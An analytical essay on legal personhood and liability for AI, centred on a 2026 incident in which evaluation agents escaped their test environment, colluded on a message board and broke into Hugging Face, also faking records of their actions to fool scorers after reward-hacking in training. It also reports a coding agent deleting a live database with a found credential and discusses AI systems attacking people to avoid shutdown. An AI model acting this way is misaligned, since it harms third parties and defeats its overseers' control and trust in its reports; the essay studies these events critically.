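Companies contain people who understand moral reasons. When an inspector tells a ferry company that its door checks are inadequate, someone there understands what it would be like to drown. List considers the objection that a company responds to reasons only because its members do, and answers that the response of the whole company is what matters, however it comes about. If he is right, an AI system could respond to reasons by some other mechanism. But the analogy fails here if a company understands moral reasons only through its staff, because a model has no staff.

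Current models can discuss an inspector's objection in detail and revise a plan because of it, which is more than List could assume in 2021. But the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its behaviour. The correction may also be lost when the conversation ends, whereas a company can rewrite its procedures for every ship it runs.

Companies also hold assets. A program can control a cryptocurrency wallet, but it legally owns nothing, and personhood would change that immediately. Someone would still have to provide the money, and unless the law set a minimum, that person would decide how much an injured party could recover.

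Finally, a fine deters a company through the people who own and run it. A fine might also deter an AI agent that needed funds to finish its task, but it would not deter one that didn't. It is unclear which copy of a model to fine, because a single model may be running thousands of times at once, whereas a company has one entry in a public register. Legal personhood can give an AI system assets, but it cannot provide moral understanding or make the system care about losing those assets.

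### A shell with 50,000 euros

Suppose a delivery firm sets up a legal person for the AI agent that routes its vans, puts €50,000 into it and shields the firm's other assets from claims. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing €5 million of harm, the expected harm is €50,000 a year. But the legal person can pay at most €50,000, so its expected payment is 1% of that, or €500 a year. The people the agent might injure bear the other €49,500.

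Now suppose an engineer offers to remove the danger for €10,000 a year. This would save society €50,000 but save the firm only €500 in expected payments, so a firm that looks only at its own costs will refuse. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Ordinary companies already have it, because their shareholders normally risk only what they have invested, and lawmakers respond by requiring insurance and minimum capital. If the shell had to hold €1 million, its expected payment would rise to €10,000 and the firm would at least break even on the repair.

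Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that such remedies are weaker for AI. In his 2026 analysis, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when it is compatible with efficient care, the level of precaution that is worth its cost to everyone affected. His first concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split an activity among many of them.

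The delivery firm could replace its one shell with 20, each running a twentieth of the vans. If the capital requirement is proportional to the size of the business, each shell needs €50,000, for the same total of €1 million. But a victim can claim only against the shell that caused the accident, so the firm's total expected payment falls back to €500 and the repair again costs the firm more than it saves.

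The second difficulty is that many entities may run on the same model. Insurance works best when accidents are independent, because premiums from the many drivers who don't crash pay for the few who do. If all 20 shells, and those of a hundred other firms, use a model that misreads the same road sign, they could fail in the same week. The developer is best placed to prevent this, yet Zucca says that under present liability rules developers bear only a small part of the harm their defects cause. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells the risk to investors. Here the developer passes the risk to the victims, who cannot set a price for it.

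Financial regulators make lenders keep at least 5% of the risk in a securitisation, for a somewhat different purpose. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the firms using its model cannot pay. If nobody outside the developer could observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm from its defects.

His last difficulty is that capital requirements may not cover rare disasters. Some insurance rules require a firm to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving a year. If a shared failure has a 0.4% chance of happening in a year, and nothing else goes wrong, a firm can meet that standard without holding any capital against the failure. Spending money to make the failure even rarer would not reduce the capital it needs, so the rule gives it no incentive to do so.

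Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still work under three conditions. The law would have to add together the liabilities of entities with the same owner, make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. These conditions are sensible, but they make the new status much less attractive. If a court must look past the AI entity to its owner and developer anyway, it could hold them liable without the AI system being a legal person.

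### Duties without personhood

Legislators could also give AI systems legal duties without giving them rights or assets. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors", which owe legal duties but need not be legal persons. Developers would design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when a user orders them to. An employee ordered to hack a competitor may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent trained only to obey has neither reason to refuse, and O'Keefe and his colleagues warn of "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes for whoever controls them.

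AI agents have no legal duties to break, which is one obstacle to vicarious liability that this proposal would remove. If an AI agent had a duty not to break into computers, a court could find a breach and make the firm that deployed it pay. The court would judge the agent's conduct against the duty, but the sanction would fall on people and companies that can be affected by it.

Fraud would again be a hard case, because a court would need an agreed way of inferring intent from an agent's behaviour, similar to the definitions of deception that researchers have proposed. It is also somewhat odd to place a duty on an agent that may not understand it. This would be a serious objection if the purpose were to blame the agent, but it matters less if the purpose is to give engineers a design requirement and courts a standard to compare the agent with.

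### Rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems some rights in order to protect humans. They imagine a future system with goals that people dislike. People have a reason to shut it down or retrain it, so it has a reason to act against them first, and once people realise this, they have a reason to act sooner. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

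Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts that courts will enforce, and sue people who wrong them. Humans and AI systems could then both gain from long-term trade, and would lose those gains by fighting. Suppose a system could either steal €1 million once, after which nobody would deal with it, or earn €300,000 a year by selling its work. It does better by trading if it expects the arrangement to last at least four years. Without enforceable rights, it has little reason to expect this, because people could take its earnings at any time.

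These would be derivative rights in List's sense, because the argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious or deserving anything. It does assume that a system has lasting goals, cares about the future and believes that people will keep their side of the bargain. A system that expected to be strong enough to win a conflict in ten years might trade peacefully for nine and use the profits to prepare. The case for these rights is therefore strongest when neither side expects to gain a decisive advantage later, and nobody can be sure of that while the technology is improving quickly. The pending Ohio bill would rule out the experiment there by forbidding AI systems to own property.

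### Neither persons nor mere tools

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject legal personhood for AI, but they also think it simplistic to call AI systems "mere tools". Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) lists their four headings as artifactuality, affordance, agentivity and attribution. Roughly, a court would ask in what ways the system is a made thing, what it enables people to do, how far it acts by itself, and to whom the law should assign the result. The law must always assign the result to a human being or an existing legal person, such as a company.

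The kind of liability would vary with how transparent, supervised and predictable the system is. A hospital might face ordinary fault-based liability for a program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor who can check its reasons, but strict liability for one that adjusts drug doses overnight in ways nobody can follow. Regulators might ban some uses. Under this approach, a court could acknowledge that a system, unlike a hammer, worked out for itself how to reach a result, without making the system liable for damages.

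The scheme works only if a court can attribute the harm to somebody. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that this is possible only while an agent has an owner. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that moves money into a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server, so that nobody can trace who launched it. Nobody has documented such a system, though Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October would make the companies behind AI agents liable for their agents' hacking, but it would not help a victim who cannot find the company.

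This is the best case for treating an AI system as a legal person, since there may be no one else to sue. Even here, legal personhood would achieve little by itself. A victim could sue Lucy and win, but the court would have to find and open the wallet to collect any money.

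## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the word "rogue"

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. During the tests, AI agents running on those models left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed them to. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents had carried it out.

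Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the breach a "rogue AI incident". The word "rogue" can suggest that the agents escaped from people who had done nothing wrong, so whether it fits depends partly on what those people knew. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on 26 August. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published separate findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. Their remit covered the agents' behaviour, but not the earlier incidents in training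 or OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text. The public evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account.

### What staff saw before the breach

By OpenAI's account in the technical report, employees had at least three chances to notice the problem.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
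|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking evaluation and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |

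The break-in at Hugging Face began within days of the restart. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents in its tests had exceeded their limits more than once, which puts it in roughly the position of the owner in Exodus whose neighbours had warned him about his ox. Nobody could have confidently predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim, although OpenAI's investigators later found that agents in training had twice used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. Hugging Face could expect attacks from criminals, but it had no warning about another company's tests.

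OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. The people deciding whether to restart the evaluations therefore apparently lacked information that others in the company had. This is the problem of many hands again, and it makes the company easier to fault than any one employee. Whoever advised on 27 June that the run could continue is an obvious candidate for the moral crumple zone, but OpenAI's remedies suggest that the larger fault lay in its rules. The company is now writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. It also expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

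The company's two documents also differ by one word. In the summary, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in the technical report they "could have". By writing "should", the company admits that someone failed to do what they ought to have done, whereas "could" means only that events might have gone differently.

### The conditions OpenAI chose

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. That goal justified removing filters that stop a model from hacking, but not leaving the models unmonitored. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after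 improving its monitoring while studying the incident. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The evaluation also included tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A test of new abilities needs some problems that nobody has solved. The danger came from giving such problems to agents that rarely gave up and had little indication that stopping was acceptable. OpenAI is now training models to recognise a broken task and ask for clarification or stop.

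Training had also rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to access it, copied it, and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI says only that reinforcing it "may have contributed" to the agents' conduct. The company discovered the trend in retrospect, but researchers have known about the general problem, called reward hacking, for years. OpenAI illustrates it with a boat-racing program from a decade ago that learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race.

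In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The scale of the breach may well have been unexpected, but these causes were not new. An agent had met an impossible task on 8 May, another had left a note for its peers on 12 May, and OpenAI values persistence in its models. OpenAI had better access to this information than anyone else, even if no single employee had put it together.

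### "Arguably unauthorized"

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. One noted in its reasoning that what they were doing was "arguably unauthorized", but continued. Another wrote that it should not do real, unauthorised harm, and paused. It resumed after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and another that rejected a proposal to email a real person without consent.

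The words "arguably unauthorized" prove less about a model than they would about a human hacker, because a model's written reasoning may not describe what controls its behaviour. The refusals are better evidence, because those agents acted in line with what they wrote. They met a minimal version of List and Pettit's test by judging an option to be wrong and then not taking it. The agent that accepted "GO" as permission could state a rule but apparently did not understand that another agent had no authority to waive it.

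None of this shows that any agent cared about Hugging Face or its users. It is also weak evidence about a model's character. OpenAI found that only two models took part in the break-in, so the agents that refused and the agents that joined were probably running on the same models.

The notes do show a difficulty in criminal law. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The agents had something like knowledge but can't be prosecuted, and a prosecutor who charged the company would have to show that it acted knowingly. A civil claim for negligence would avoid this problem, because it depends on what OpenAI ought to have foreseen.

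### What "rogue" implies

When Nick Leeson's hidden trades ruined Barings Bank in 1995, newspapers called him a rogue trader. The official inquiry still criticised his managers, who had let him both make trades and run the office that settled them. In ordinary English, then, calling an employee a rogue doesn't imply that the company is blameless.

The agents were rogue in the sense that they did things OpenAI had not intended and its controls were supposed to prevent, which is close to the definition of misalignment. But Leeson knew the bank's rules as an adult with a life outside the bank, and he could have resigned. The agents' training had sometimes rewarded them for breaking the rules of a task. "Rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they turned against their training, since in one respect they were applying it.

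Politicians have used the word "rogue" to demand more from companies. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu presented as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". The word can also flatter a company, and the fact that no human gave the order can serve as an excuse as well as a reason for stricter rules. Hutchins thought OpenAI's first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and one television station's headline reported OpenAI as saying that its technology "acted on its own".

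### The argument over Dwarkesh Patel's account

On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), a long retelling of the incident in what he called plain English. It describes three secret AI "civilizations", each rising from the ashes of the last. In his telling, the agents felt time pass, became giddy with excitement and died. The next day the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of Seth's argument in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth thinks such language distracts attention from OpenAI's poor containment and testing, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

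Patel's account gives some support to Seth's first worry. Patel says that humans stayed "more or less in the dark about the scope of the conspiracy", which makes the staff sound like victims of a plot, even though some of them had found the message board in June and let the evaluation continue. Patel also criticises the company, calling AI training "kinda sloppy" and explaining that OpenAI accidentally sets impossible tasks.

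Seth's second point is less convincing. He wrote that agents do what their code tells them, "just as water finds its way down a slope". But no programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, and water can't act on a mistake, as these agents did. Most of them already had the answers to their tasks, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept going, and looked for information at Hugging Face, because they wrongly thought the scoring software would check how they had got the answers. The attack could not have improved their scores. An explanation that mentions only training and reward leaves out this mistake, which is hard to describe without saying that the agents believed something false.

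The critics use some of this vocabulary themselves. Seth wrote that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". The MIT economist Christian Catalini blamed the incentives on AI companies. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), he said the agents had no evil intent and were "solving the problem" that people had repeatedly trained them on. But solving a problem is something an agent does. Catalini is probably right about the cause, but explaining how training gave a system an aim doesn't show that the system has no aim.

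Henry Shevlin distinguishes shallow mental concepts from deep ones. "Believed" and "tried" are shallow in this sense because they describe patterns in what the agents did, and the records contain plenty of evidence for those patterns. "Giddy" and "desperate" are deep because they describe feelings. Messages in capital letters are weak evidence of feelings, since a model trained on human writing will imitate excitement. "Died" applies only to something that was alive. Seth's objections are therefore strong against "giddy", "desperate" and "died", but weak against "believed" and "tried".

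"Self-sacrifice" is partly accurate. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Google DeepMind asked AI safety researchers to stop using it, along with "suicide", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, wrote that the agents had shown altruism towards the swarm. Some agents did run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the others useful information. However, at least one recruiter urged an agent to volunteer because it had no score left to lose, in which case volunteering was not much of a sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments", which describes the risk without implying heroism.

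In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, Hurley (2026) finds that a person's employer does not predict which side they take in the wider dispute. Kasirzadeh and Shevlin both work at Google DeepMind, yet Shevlin warned of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman insists the technology is a tool, while a researcher who posts as Roon thinks picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future. Sriram Krishnan recommended Patel's post for its timeline but objected that the agents were not civilisations and had no desires.

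One can take Roon's advice without believing that machines have minds. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026) dismissed AI sentience as a category error but still largely sided with him. It compared the approach to Milton Friedman's view that an economic theory with unrealistic assumptions can be worth keeping if it predicts well. The software engineer Goedecke's *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* also defends human terms mainly as a better way to predict what agents will do. This is Dennett's intentional stance. Patel made a similar case in a reply quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He wrote that he would not hesitate to call an alien species a civilisation if it behaved this way, and that the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without words such as intention and motivation. His argument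 supports those words better than it supports "civilisation", which usually implies far more than sharing notes for a few weeks.

Human terms might have helped in June. Responders traced an alert about unusual network activity to an evaluation and concluded that the run could continue. If someone had told them that hundreds of agents might soon be working together to get past the company's controls, they might have stopped it. This is speculation, but a technically correct description could make a problem seem routine. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, told Axios that earlier cheating had looked like students glancing at an answer sheet, whereas this was like a whole class plotting to break into the teacher's office. A manager can learn from that comparison what has changed and what to look for next.

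Matthew Kenney objected to human terms for a different reason. He said they shift blame "from the company to some abstract entity", when the bottom line was that OpenAI built a system that hacked Hugging Face. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two staff members of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had made a similar complaint in January. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, they argued that human terms let large technology companies control the debate over regulation. Altman's preference for the word "tool" is some evidence against a simple version of this complaint, in which companies use human terms to deflect blame, since his company would have the most to gain from blaming the agents. Experiments can test whether readers blame the company less when they see human terms.

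Part of the trouble is that "agent" has several meanings. In an abstract posted on Language Log (*"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*, 2026), Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue that many AI terms combine a narrow technical definition with everyday human associations, so that speakers can benefit from both. An engineer may mean only a program that acts in several steps, but the public thinks of a person, and a lawyer thinks of a person who works on another's behalf.

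### One sentence in three versions

The incident can be put in a sentence about the agents, about the machinery or about the company:

- *Agentic:* The agents knew they lacked permission, but they broke into Hugging Face to learn how to beat their test.
- *Mechanical:* After training that reinforced ways around task limits, the models generated commands that opened Hugging Face's servers.
- *Company-centred:* OpenAI broke into Hugging Face by running models it had rewarded for cheating, without its usual monitoring.

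The agentic version explains why the agents chose that target, but it leaves out both the agents that refused and everyone who designed the test. Saying the agents "knew" also goes further than a few lines of written reasoning can support. A reader would look for the solution in the agents' attitudes and might not ask why nobody was watching them.

The mechanical version avoids doubtful claims about minds, but it leaves out any purpose. Someone who read only this sentence could not tell whether the models were searching for something or had hit the servers by accident, and so could not guess what they might try next. Like the agentic version, it also fails to identify who should answer for the harm, since neither "training that reinforced" nor "the agents knew" mentions who trained the models.

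The company-centred version puts the blame where the evidence best supports it, but it sounds as if OpenAI ordered the breach. It also makes the event look like an ordinary lapse that better controls would prevent. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* mocks this attitude by comparing it to saying that of course dragons will burn down the town if nobody chains them properly, and then breeding bigger dragons. The criticism is fair, because a model that can get around one set of controls may get around the next.

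A longer sentence can avoid most of these faults: "OpenAI tested models without its usual monitoring, after training that had rewarded cheating, and agents running on them broke into Hugging Face to find out how the test was scored." This includes the agents' aim and the company's decisions, and leaves out any claim about what the agents felt or deserved.

Something like this would satisfy the useful half of the advice journalists have received. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) quotes an Associated Press warning that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The agency told reporters to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Reporters can do that without accepting the warning, which takes a side in several open disputes. The columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, compares the agents to a young relative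 who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. Nobody would say the child had gone wild or escaped containment, she writes, since it was only a child with good pattern recognition and plenty of motivation. The comparison undercuts the word "rogue", but it explains the child's behaviour by skill and motive, as Patel explains the agents'.

### The Federal Trade Commission's answer

In late September Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned AI companies about the word "rogue". He said that accountability for such AI lies with the humans who operate it, not with the tools (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). By early October the agency was planning to seek information and testimony from executives at leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI (Milwaukee Sun, *FTC probes AI labs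 over potential risks to consumers*).

Ferguson's emphasis was different two years earlier. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers. The two positions are compatible, because harm from Rytr's tool would come through a dishonest customer who could be held to account, while the Hugging Face case involved no such person between the developer and the harm.

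Ferguson's principle still doesn't settle who is liable for what. The FTC's power over unfair practices depends on substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and the main victim in July was another company. Zweifel-Keegan adds that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far as consumer protection law does. "Operator" can also be ambiguous. In this case it can only mean OpenAI, which trained the models, designed the test and ran it, but the word is harder to apply when different companies do these things.

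Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) describes a case of that kind. In April a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted a storage volume that held the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used a credential it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS, Anthropic, the cloud provider and Cursor's maker each controlled something that could have prevented this. Brinsa objects to saying that systems "decide", but then writes that the agent "decided on its own" to fix a problem. The slip does little harm, because in the rest of his account he asks who gave the agent its access.

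### Words for misbehaviour in law

The choice of words matters more when legislators make it. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (Brookings, May 2026) criticises statutes in which tools "make" consequential decisions. Such wording blurs the difference between a system producing an output and a person choosing to act on it. The paper recommends using verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank" for systems and reserving "decide" for people and institutions. It also recommends that laws name the developer, deployer or contractor who has each duty.

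This is good advice for a program that ranks job applicants. An applicant who reads "The employer rejected everyone whom the software scored below 60" knows whom to challenge and on what basis. Brookings also points out that a contract for software that can "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the images, the required accuracy and the tolerable errors. The advice is harder to follow when a law needs to cover attempts by an AI system to get around human control.

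California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law can therefore describe a model as deceiving its developer without moving any duty away from people, because the company still has to report the incident. This answers much of Brookings's worry about accountability.

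Its worry about precision is more serious, because the law does not define "deceptive techniques". The July incident shows why a definition matters. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about tricking the automated scorer, never people. It is unclear whether a scorer counts as "monitoring", or whether a test designed to elicit hacking counts as one designed to elicit deceit.

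Legislators could replace the phrase with operational language, such as "the model produced a record that differs from the actions it took". That would be easier to check, but it would also cover a corrupted log file. To exclude accidents, they could keep the word and define deception functionally, without claiming that a model has a guilty mind.

SB 53 uses another method. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done them. This comparison lets officials classify the conduct without deciding whether a model can commit a crime. It works less well for theft than for a physical attack, because a human who takes something commits theft only if they intend to keep it.

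The European Union's AI Act uses "deceptive" in a rule that protects the public from AI products, whereas the Californian provision protects a developer's control over its own model. The Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the objective or the effect, so a regulator need not prove that anyone, human or machine, intended it. A companion chatbot that manipulated lonely users into spending money might break the European rule without being reportable in California, and an agent that hid its actions from its developer might be reportable in California without breaking the European rule.

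The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fits the July events more closely. It lists "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers should consider when they assess risks, and it explains lawlessness by comparison with the legal duties of a person in a similar position. "Colluding" describes what the agents on the message board did better than "exchanging data" would, because many programs exchange data with permission. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the breach. SB 53 covers such models more directly, since it requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

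METR wants companies to report more than these laws require. Under its proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, developers would log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR says it has documented dozens of such incidents across the major AI companies. A central question for investigators would be which "motives" lay behind the behaviour.

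An investigator needs to know an agent's motives, or something equivalent, though Brookings would presumably object to the word. An agent that fakes a record to fool a scoring program may leave the same traces in a log as one that fakes it to avoid its developer's notice. A developer could address the first case by changing what the scorer rewards, but the second would call for restricting the model itself and checking everything else it had reported.

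## How people assign blame when an AI system is involved

Jurors in an American injury trial can divide the fault by percentage among the victim and the people or companies involved. An AI system cannot receive a share because it is not a legal person, so a juror who thinks the system was partly at fault has to assign that share to the other parties. Nobody can observe this shift in a real verdict, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied it in an experiment with mock jurors, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

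The participants were 199 American adults with university degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judged two of four invented accidents. The victim always lost $100,000, and nobody on trial had meant any harm.

- *Fake kidnapping:* A fan clones an influencer's voice with an AI tool and other software and shares the recordings. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her.
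- *Weight-loss plan:* A man passes on an AI-written diet to a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend ignores the AI's warning about kidney conditions and ends up in hospital.
- *Leaked manuscript:* An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot whose maker trains it on users' files. Other users extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
- *Data loss:* A restaurant owner asks an AI system to speed up his website. It deletes files belonging to a shop that shares the server, whose owner had ignored advice to make backups.

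In each case the same company developed and deployed the system, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer.

Participants first learned a simplified test for negligence, part of which was whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. In the first round they divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. They then learned that the system could not bear fault, and divided the fault among the other three. In the last round they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

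### Where the machine's share went

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) assigned the AI system some fault at least once. They blamed it most often for the leaked manuscript (40% of judgments) and the data loss (37%), where the company's product had helped cause the harm, and least often for the weight-loss plan (10%). Nguyen and colleagues report how often jurors blamed the system but not the average share of fault they assigned to it. The shares they quote range from 2% to 65%, and two judgments gave the system all the fault.

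One juror gave the system 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone. The same juror saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics of agentic vocabulary fear this kind of reasoning. Another juror gave the system 35% but noted that the system could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

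Jurors did not need to think that the system had feelings to find it at fault. Two-thirds rated the AI systems they used themselves at zero for capacity to feel both pain and pleasure. These ratings, like those for planning and self-control, predicted little about how much fault a juror gave the machine.

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for what happens when the AI system's share ends up with the victim or the user instead of the company. They illustrate it with three jurors who began with the same figures for the leaked manuscript: 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI system. In the second round:

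- The first juror moved all 15 points to the company, so nothing leaked.
- The second scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion, dividing each by 0.85. The author's share rose to 12%, the company's to 47% and the editor's to 41%.
- The third chose 25% for the author, 30% for the company and 45% for the editor.

If the company should take on the machine's whole share, the second juror gave 8 of the 15 points to the wrong people. No blame leaked if jurors should instead keep the other parties' shares in proportion. The third juror's blame leaked by either standard. Oddly, this juror also lowered the company's share by ten points when there was more fault to distribute, and seems to have reconsidered the whole case.

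By the first benchmark, blame shifted in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system (73%). It shifted to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the second benchmark, it shifted in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

The higher figure assumes that a company should answer for its AI system as an employer does for an employee, which the researchers discuss but don't fully endorse. The lower figure, 27%, seems fairer, since American courts usually divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay among the other defendants in proportion to their fault. But even 27% may overstate the effect of removing the AI system, because some jurors might have changed their minds anyway when they divided the fault a second time. The study had no comparison group to test this, since every participant learned that the system could not bear fault.

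### What leaked blame costs the victim

Under the simplest rules, a victim's share of fault reduces the award, and each defendant pays only its own share. The table applies these rules to the three jurors' second-round figures. The last two columns are for the case where the editor has no money.

| Juror | Author / company / editor | Full award | Author receives | Author receives under a 51% rule |
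|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Second | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Compared with the first juror's figures, the third juror's cost the author $15,000 if everyone can pay and $25,000 if the editor cannot.

The last column shows a "liability cliff", a threshold at which a small change in fault causes a large change in the amount paid. Some American states make a defendant with at least 51% of the fault pay the whole award if the other defendant cannot. The first juror puts the company above that threshold and the second puts it below, so a difference of eight points in the company's share costs the author $43,000. Contributory negligence, an older rule, has a steeper cliff, because a victim with any fault receives nothing. Under that rule, the author would get nothing from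 any of these jurors, and a victim who started with no fault could lose the whole award if one point shifted to them.

The third round tested whether jurors would change their findings to get around such a threshold. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed it after the juror had learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not. With all four rules combined, findings that favoured the victim increased by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

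Jurors who moved their figures across the compensation threshold rarely admitted why. One had assigned 50% of the fault to the data-loss victim, which under the rule just explained meant no compensation. The juror lowered this to 49%, calling it "a small adjustment", which gave the victim $51,000. Another raised the company's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the file would be safe, though nothing in the story suggested that.

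Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that a victim could collect the full award from any defendant at fault. Under the third juror's figures, the company would then owe $75,000 even if the editor had no money. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but it would not restore the $15,000 that the author lost because fault was shifted to him. California's ban on the autonomy defence would not restore it either, since a company could still blame the victim.

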